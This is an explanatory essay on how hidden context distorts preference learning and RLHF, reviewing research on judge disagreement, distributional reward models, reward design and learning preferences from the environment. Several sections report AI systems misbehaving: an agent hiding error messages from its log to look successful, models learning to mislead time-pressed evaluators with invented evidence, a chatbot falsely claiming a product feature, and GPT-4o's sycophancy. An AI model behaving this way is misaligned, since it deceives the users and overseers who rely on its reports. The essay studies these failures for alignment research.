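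A better algorithm can't always recover the average value from the same data. Suppose leaving the jigsaw is always worth 0. In one household, moving it is worth 3 on half the evenings and −1 on the others, for an average of 1. In another, moving it is worth 1 on half the evenings and −3 on the others, for an average of −1. Judges in both households choose to move it exactly half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these numbers to prove that no method based only on such choices can always rank options by their average value.

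### Why judges may gain by misreporting

Judges who understand the rule can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the table above, the 60% who like A would get B. Suppose a quarter of them, or 15% of all judges, claim to prefer C to B. B now beats C only 75% of the time, so its Borda count falls to 57.5% and A wins with 60%. The judges who lied get an answer worth 10 to them instead of 3.

This works because A's result depends partly on how B does against C. With only two options there is nothing to gain, since the most a student who needs the aid information can do is choose it.

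*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods designed for people with diverse preferences can reward lying. With one of them, a single dishonest judge can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k judges, any method that never rewards lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Their proof relies on a classic voting theorem that such a method must either obey one fixed judge or always choose between the same two options. Their compromise uses the median of the judges' estimated preferences, which, under some extra assumptions, leaves judges little to gain from lying.

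These results concern what judges could do. To lie successfully, a judge has to guess how the others will choose, which is probably hard for a contractor who sees a small share of the pairs. It would be easier for an organised group rating a public chatbot.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* (DPL), which estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices with this formula:

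P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A large σ means the option's value varies a lot with hidden context. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread in both versions is meant to represent missing context rather than a shortage of data, so it would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

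The researchers tested DPL on a dataset from Anthropic in which judges had compared some answers for helpfulness and honesty, and others for harmlessness. They pooled the comparisons without labelling which criterion each one used, and measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the text explained 89% of the variation on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone and 53% on the mixture. In the other version, the figures were 63%, 53% and 41%.

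Both versions therefore detected that something was missing from the mixture. But 53% came from mixed data in one version and from unmixed data in the other, so a developer can't interpret that figure without something to compare it with.

The researchers also tested whether this information could help against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. The "cautious" rows compare answers by the score that the model predicts each answer has only a 1% chance of falling below.

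| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

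The improvement came from the cautious rule. Without it, both versions of DPL estimated a range but preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is both very helpful and very harmful, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st-percentile score is about −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so the cautious rule picks the refusal.

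These results are promising, but they measure the reward model's scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The researchers also had to alter the data, because most prompts in the original harmlessness part were attempts to get a harmful answer, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which question the judges had answered. They had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human judges, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time.

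The unaltered data support a more optimistic conclusion about learned objectives. A reward model can pick up unrecorded context if something visible indicates it. For example, four extra chairs in a clip might show that guests are coming.

### What a range of scores cannot tell

DPL can detect that context is missing, but it can't identify which context applies. It might learn that moving the jigsaw is sometimes very good and sometimes very bad, but it would have no information about whether guests are coming tonight. Someone would still have to connect the robot to the family's calendar, or have it ask.

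The cautious rule can also favour the wrong option. Suppose the model scores the aid information at 10 points for 20% of students and −1 for the rest, and scores other content at 0 for everyone. The rule drops the aid information because its lowest score is −1, even though its average is 1.2. The rule works well for answers that could do serious harm in some contexts, but it can drop answers that a minority urgently needs.

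Because DPL estimates a separate range for each option, it also doesn't record which preferences belong to the same person. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, show why this matters when a machine makes several decisions in a row. Suppose one flatmate wants the robot to water the plants and feed the fish, and another wants it to clean the bicycle. Under DPL, each of the three jobs appears to please half the household. If the robot has time for only two, DPL's estimates don't show that doing the plants and fish would please only one flatmate, while doing the plants and bicycle would give each of them something.

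Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of reward functions, so that each flatmate can have one that fits their preferences. Their method puts the comparisons in random order and keeps only the candidate functions that get the first one right, then the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that no remaining candidate gets right. Different orders favour different people, so repeating the process produces a varied set without anyone having to label who made which choice. The robot still needs some evidence from the person in front of it to choose among the functions.

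### How often judges agree

Judges often disagree. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, a person's choice matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, and the simulated judge's choice did so 65% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data from a list of topics, reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples, compared with a more usual 60–75%. The rate depends on the task, the instructions and whose choices researchers compare, though about 65% is common.

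Agreement of about 65% can also arise in different ways. Judges might all agree on 30% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Or 77% of them might disagree with the other 23% on every pair, which gives 0.77² + 0.23², also about 0.65. More careful judging would raise agreement in the first case but not in the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why judges disagreed in two datasets of conversations with language models. Judges disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding cases where everyone was nearly indifferent. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, often assigning more than one.

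An ambiguous prompt was a cause of disagreement between judges in 20% of the sample from one dataset and 22% from the other. For example, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database server). One answer described such a server, and the other behaved like one. Judges who chose differently may have wanted the same thing from a chatbot but read the request differently, and one more sentence from the user would probably have clarified the request.

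Other disagreements would remain even if the prompt were clearer. The length of the answer was a cause in 38% and 44% of cases, and judges also differed over how technical an explanation should be. Mistakes in the answers, which some judges may have missed, contributed to disagreement in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement is not simple error. However, they inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with one another about them.

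Ambiguity and disagreement also overlap. A judge may prefer a simple explanation as a matter of taste, or because they are imagining a user who is new to the subject. In the second case, the judges agree about what is good for a beginner but imagine different users.

### Do reward models notice?

Zhang and colleagues found that when people were divided over two answers, standard reward models favoured one about as strongly as when people agreed, rather than giving the two similar scores. This happened even when the models were trained on every judge's choice instead of the majority's. In a test of how well they could pick out seriously divided pairs, the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

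They also retested the version of DPL that uses a mean and standard deviation. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, but it predicted people's choices correctly only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with about 65–68% for standard models trained on the same data. Their improved version, which accounts for ties and for how strongly each judge preferred an answer, scored 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. Another of their models, which predicts the full spread of judges' ratings, reached 0.65 but needs ratings instead of comparisons.

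The retest considerably weakens the case for DPL as a practical detector. DPL worked well when researchers had mixed two opposed objectives in equal parts, but ordinary disagreements have many causes, and even the improved models detect them only a little better than chance.

### Telling noise from disagreement

Some of the difficulty lies in how developers collect the data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish between people who waver, people who firmly disagree and people who have no preference. Suppose judges split evenly between two clips:

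| What lies behind the split | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees with herself | Judges who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data contain only the first column of percentages, which is the same in every row. Asking the same judge again reveals the firm camps, and letting judges decline to choose reveals the lack of preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these two methods together are enough to measure all three quantities. This matters because developers can average out wavering, but they may need to treat firm camps differently and ask more questions when nobody has a preference.

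This remedy is sensible and would add little work, since developers could collect the extra answers for a small sample. So far the evidence for it comes from simulated data, and real judges may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Repeating the question also doesn't separate ambiguity from disagreement about values. A judge who always reads "pretend you are a server" as a request for role-play will answer consistently, so their reading of the prompt will look like a firm position on values.

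*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored answers, and found that the typical judge, not just a careless few, routinely gave clearly different scores on similar prompts. Some of this inconsistency may still come from context, because two similar prompts can differ in a detail that matters.

### What a single comparison leaves out

Even when a judge has a stable view, a single choice doesn't show her reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the Anthropic dataset. On the same scale from chance to perfect, none scored above 0.74 at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. When they added four measurements (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt), the best model reached 0.84.

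All four measurements come from text the models already had, so the improvement suggests that some context that seems hidden is actually in the text, and that the models had not learned its importance from comparisons alone.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who hold several priorities at once. Someone may be unable to decide whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers because both matter so much, or whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag because neither matters. A forced choice records both kinds of indecision as ordinary preferences. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what they wanted.

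Some priorities concern a pattern across many cases rather than any single case. Suppose a parent wants the robot to interrupt her two children equally often. If it shows her two clips and asks which child it should have interrupted, she can't answer without knowing what it does on other evenings. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases can entirely miss the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the learner accounts for the possibility that people have them. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, so the parent would have to state the priority or judge the robot's behaviour over a whole month.

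## What happens when the judges themselves lack the context?

In the dinner guest example, the judge had the context but the reward model never received it. Often the judge doesn't have it either. A household robot might break a cup and sweep the pieces under the fridge, where the owner can't see them. She might watch it scrub a cast-iron pan without knowing that scrubbing strips the coating. Or she might be pleased that it has stored her jigsaw in the garage, then find a month later that the damp has warped the pieces. Each time, she rates the robot more highly than she would if she knew everything, and a reward model that predicts her ratings perfectly will repeat her mistake. A better camera would reveal the broken cup, but it wouldn't help with the pan or the jigsaw.

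### Judges who cannot see what happened

The people who judged the simulated robot hand from flat images couldn't see that it wasn't grasping anything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out when training will teach a system to exploit such gaps. In their model, the judge sees part of what happened, guesses the rest, and tends to prefer the attempt she thinks was better. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

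One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the judge reads only its log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. This adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If CUDA then fails, the log mentions only the driver, as if the agent had stopped after installing it. The judge dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts a further *r* points.

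Suppose *r* is 5 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. When a log mentions only the driver, a trusting judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, while a suspicious judge puts the chance at 60%.

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the trusting judge | How it looks to the suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
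| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The trusting judge values a log that mentions only the driver at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, and a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her score for the agent by 3 points, although it lowers the true score by 5. In this example, RLHF favours hiding errors whenever the judge's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated judgements, the agents' behaviour changed at the predicted point.

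More suspicious judges can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA installs only 20% of the time, trying is worth −1 on average, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious judge would assume the short log hides a failure and value it at −5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the judge rates a visible failure above a short log.

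Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating its performance. They call it *deceptive inflation* when the agent looks better by making the judge overestimate its performance, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. They prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the judge, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must do at least one of these things. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more would not help.

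One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the judge believes. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests where standard RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those results to luck. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the judge's choices show only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. She values both equally, but a reward function could fit her choices while giving a very high score to success with error messages switched off. An agent trained on that reward function could still learn to hide errors.

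The remedy also requires somebody to know what the judge believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to make this easier by describing a belief as a list of features and how strongly the judge thinks each is present. But it acknowledges that nobody has a full list of the features people use, so the model could not be precise.

The installation example is deliberately small, but the situation is common. Lang and colleagues point out that people give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it read.

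### Judges who cannot assess what they see

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied judges who had the relevant material but little time to use it. They trained two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

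The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes, and most people would need more than ten to read it. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how the students checked programs.

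After RLHF, people approved the models' work more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong work they approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
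| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so the evaluators weren't trying less hard. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every version, which means the increase didn't come from just a few gullible people.

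Before RLHF, contradictions or irrelevant invented evidence often exposed the reading model's wrong answers. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct work instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But the models are old and small, and the researchers didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we can't tell from the figures how large the effect would be today.

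### Judges who approve now and regret it later

Sometimes the judge can't know whether a result is good until later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In one shopping task, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three televisions has it. If she rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, it can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K, but this doesn't work if she waits until she has used the television.

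Their method has a language model simulate what the customer buys and whether it meets her needs. The judge sees this result before giving a rating. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot's praise can't improve the simulated television, so exaggeration is less likely to raise the rating.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by what the customer needed. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 scored 0.75. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing.

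They then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people, who rated the conversation once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Ratings used in training | Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | Rating after | Average purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

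The two chatbots seem about equally good on the first rating, but the difference afterwards is large. It is encouraging that a simulated result was enough to produce this difference. However, the ratings used for training came from a language model playing the customer, so the study doesn't show how real people's immediate ratings would have trained the chatbot.

The missing fact, whether a television has 8K, was also unusually easy to supply because it has a yes-or-no answer. A simulation would show the jigsaw warping only if it included the damp garage and covered a month. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences depend on one another over a long period. Even the customers in their study learned only about what they bought, so someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have known to regret it.

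### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. It can start with the people who provide the training data. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that judges in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model on such preferences sometimes made it more agreeable and less truthful.

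In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

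The tests before release also depended heavily on approval. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for the model explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when the measurements look good.

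In its first statement, reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This matches the problem that Liang and colleagues describe, and shows that it can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report whether the users who had approved the answers later regretted it.

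### Judges who pay too little attention

A judge may have all the information and enough time, and still overlook what matters because she is on her hundredth comparison of the day. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models how this affects a reward model. People often check what is easy to check, such as length or fluency, and miss what takes effort. Xing doesn't track which features a judge notices, but instead represents her inattention as a weakening of the whole difference between two options:

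log-odds of choosing a over b = η + β × Δ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that she chooses *a* to the chance that she chooses *b*. Δ is how much better she would judge *a* to be than *b* after thinking it through. β is how much attention she gives this comparison, and η is any habitual bias, such as favouring the option on the left. If η is zero and β is the same for every comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale.

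The reward model can go wrong when β varies between pairs. Suppose two clips of a tidy table differ by 0.2 points and the judge watches them carefully, so β is 1. Another two clips differ by 4 points because in one the robot leaves a newspaper on the hot stove, but this is so easy to miss that β is 0.05. In both cases β × Δ is 0.2, so the judge picks the better clip 55% of the time. The reward model will score the clips in each pair as almost equally good, which is badly wrong for the pair with the newspaper.

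Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. Suppose answer A is worth 2 points, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A is long and technical, so judges struggle to compare it with the others and prefer it to each only 60% of the time. B and C are short, and judges prefer B to C 88% of the time. B then wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the reward model ranks B first. The model is again ranking by Borda count, but here the judges agree about what they want.

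Xing proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and habit, no matter how many choices there are or how large the reward model is. Even when the level of attention is known, a judge who is a tenth as attentive may have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to show which of two options is better.

Xing looked for signs of this in real data, using 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up, so if they are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, they must be 2.4 for A over C. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes didn't fit this pattern, more than the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008), but a single score per model still fitted the votes quite well. Xing also notes that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same result, so the test doesn't show that inattention was responsible.

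Response times might help. In another experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices alone revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Xing therefore suggests that developers record how long judges take. This seems worth trying, but judges may also decide quickly because they skimmed two long answers, and judging angles is much simpler than judging advice.

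### Can judges be helped?

The natural response is to give judges more time, or an AI assistant that points out mistakes or argues the other side. Xing's model suggests testing whether any such help makes judges more sensitive to the differences that matter.

More time helps when the judge already has all the information she needs. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But the people whose judgements trained the first reward model in the table had no time limit either, and the evaluators' error rate rose most with that model. The reward model may have learned their judgements badly, but giving the judges unlimited time was evidently not enough. More time also can't help a judge find an error message that was never logged.

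AI critiques mostly catch errors in work the judge can already see. They could help a judge find the faults in a program, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Results since then favour giving judges evidence rather than opinions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking whether sentences were factually correct. Across 280 examples, only search results with supporting evidence significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%. They also worked significantly better than a debate between AIs or the AI's verdict and confidence. The paper suggests that some forms of help may benefit people when the AI is right and harm them when it is wrong. Search results restore missing context by giving the judge facts she didn't have.

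Debate has done better in other studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI systems argued opposite sides of disputed Covid-19 claims before people with either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges did 10% better overall than when a single AI adviser argued one side, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit doesn't carry over to weaker AI judges, which matters because developers often use AI models in place of human judges.

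The Covid-19 study compared debate with a one-sided adviser, while the other study compared it with search results, so their results conflict less than they seem to. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people in earlier experiments made many of their mistakes with a single adviser because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent has a reason to raise that evidence. Debate can therefore restore context as well as catch errors, if a debater knows the missing fact and the judge can check it.

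Another approach is to split a difficult judgement into easier ones, as in Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some parts will still need judgement, and that experts may disagree about them. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether this is true of the hardest research tasks.

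These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, which let the researchers measure accuracy. Whether the robot should have moved the jigsaw depends on what the family wanted to do with the jigsaw. An assistant could go through the clip frame by frame and point out the newspaper on the stove. But if only the daughter knows she has finished with the jigsaw, neither a debate nor a web search will reveal it.

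## Can the machine be given the context, or be made to ask for it?

Only the daughter may know whether she has finished with her jigsaw, in which case the robot could ask her. But a robot that asked about everything, including the newspaper and the colour of the tablecloth, would be more trouble than clearing the table by hand, so it has to work out which circumstances might matter. Researchers have looked for clues in the situations a designer had in mind, in the way people have already arranged their surroundings, and in written descriptions of the context. They have also tried to teach machines when a particular feature matters and what to ask about it.

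### Treating the reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

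"Inverse Reward Design" suggests that the robot should treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the places she designed it for. None of those places contained lava. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same driving there, so her choice of function is evidence about her view of grass but not of lava. People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we assume that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

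The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind:

P(w̃ given w\*) ∝ exp(β × average of w\* · φ(ξ))

φ(ξ) lists the *features* of a route ξ, which are measurable aspects such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The weights w̃ are the points Alice wrote down for each feature, and w\* are the points that would express what she really wants. The average is over the routes a robot following w̃ would take in her test environment, and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer the probable values of w\* from w̃.

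Suppose a designer gives the household robot 1 point for each object it removes, and tests it in kitchens with plates and newspapers but no jigsaws. The robot then meets a table with four plates and a 500-piece jigsaw. Removing a piece might really be worth 1 point, nothing, or −1 point:

| True value of removing a piece | Score for removing only the plates | Score for removing everything |
|---|---|---|
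| 1 | 4 | 504 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 4 | −496 |

All three possibilities lead to the same behaviour in a kitchen without a jigsaw, so the tests give no reason to favour any of them. If they are equally likely, both plans score 4 on average, so the average doesn't help the robot choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the plan with the better worst case, which is to leave the jigsaw alone (4 rather than −496).

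The experiments used small simulated maps. In the easier tests, the robot had a sensor for each kind of terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each square, none of which identified lava. Alice's reward function came from 1,000 examples of the terrains she knew about. The robot still avoided lava far better than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to infer what Alice wanted from the sorted terrain, which made it harder to tell where her reward function was unreliable.

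This is an elegant way to find where a designer's foresight ended, but it doesn't supply what she left out. The robot described in the table would leave the jigsaw alone even if guests were at the door. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such caution makes a robot avoid good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Caution also depends on a reference point. If doing nothing counts as zero, the robot does nothing whenever it is very unsure.

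Someone must also keep a record of the tests. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot needs data on which reward function the designer chose, which others she could have chosen, and how it would have behaved under each. A company could probably keep this record for a written reward. For a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, the company would have to know which circumstances the judges had in mind.

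### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A robot can also learn from its surroundings, because people have usually been living in them for a while. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot whose owner tells it to go to a purple door. A vase is in the way, and she forgets to say that the robot shouldn't break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

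The same reasoning lets the robot infer, without being told, that the family probably cares about the jigsaw. Suppose a family that didn't care about it would spoil it on 20% of days, and a family that did care would spoil it on 1%. If the robot starts out thinking both equally likely, one day with the jigsaw intact raises the probability that the family cares to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.80), or 55%. After a week with it intact, the probability is 0.99⁷/(0.99⁷ + 0.80⁷), or 82%.

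Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the room as it now is. It looks for the reward function under which someone pursuing it would have been most likely to leave the room in this state. The robot adds this inferred reward to the one in its instructions. They compared it with three alternatives in small simulated rooms:

| Task | Follow instructions literally | Penalise every change | Penalise changes that cut off other states | Infer preferences from the room |
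|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't break a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replace the train's battery, as instructed | Yes | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Yes |
| Replace the battery without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Don't break a vase the owner never passed | No | Yes | Yes | No |

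A general rule against changing things fails when people want something to change. In the train task, the rule made the robot break the train to stop it from moving. By contrast, the new method inferred from two apples in a basket that the owner wanted apples picked. This is good evidence that a machine can learn unstated preferences, at least in rooms this simple.

The last row of the table shows a gap in that evidence. The owner had no reason to go near the distant vase, so the intact vase didn't show that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

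The robot also sometimes did the right thing for the wrong reason. In the battery task, it inferred that the owner wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries, since one had disappeared. The room alone provides almost no evidence for choosing between these explanations. A robot that had learned to dislike batteries could do harm, for example by removing them from a torch or smoke alarm.

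A room also reflects what people haven't got round to doing. The dirty plates are on the table because dinner has just finished, but a robot that assumed the family had spent a month arranging the kitchen might conclude that they like the plates there. Shah and colleagues found a version of this problem in the apple task. When the algorithm assumed that the owner had been active for much longer than she had, it inferred from the two apples she had picked that she wasn't very interested in them. They also point out that people want some things that no one's actions brought about, such as oxygen in the air.

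The algorithm needs a complete model of how actions change the room and a list of features written by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) simulates backwards from the present state to find possible histories. It concludes that information from the present state cannot completely replace other ways of teaching a reward. An instruction to clear the table is a request to change the room, so sooner or later it will conflict with what the room shows about the past. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell the owner about such a conflict than to add the reward for the instruction to the reward inferred from the room.

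### Judging within a stated context

A much more direct approach is to write the context down and give it to the reward model. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the problem into finding the context and judging which option is better within it. They show that the total error can't exceed the sum of the errors in these two steps:

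|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) × |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Δ is how much better one option is than the other overall, Δ_z is how much better it is in context z, and p(z) is the probability of that context given the prompt. A hat marks the model's estimate. The first sum measures the model's error in comparing the options within each context, and the second measures its error in estimating which context applies.

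Suppose guests come on 30% of evenings. Leaving the jigsaw is better by 2 points on ordinary evenings and worse by 4 when there are guests, so on average it is better by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 points. The table shows two ways to get this wrong.

| Model | Probability of no guests / guests | Gap with no guests / guests | Overall gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 / 0.3 | +2 / −4 | 0.2 | 0 |
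| Wrong about the context | 0.9 / 0.1 | +2 / −4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Wrong within a context | 0.7 / 0.3 | +2 / −1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

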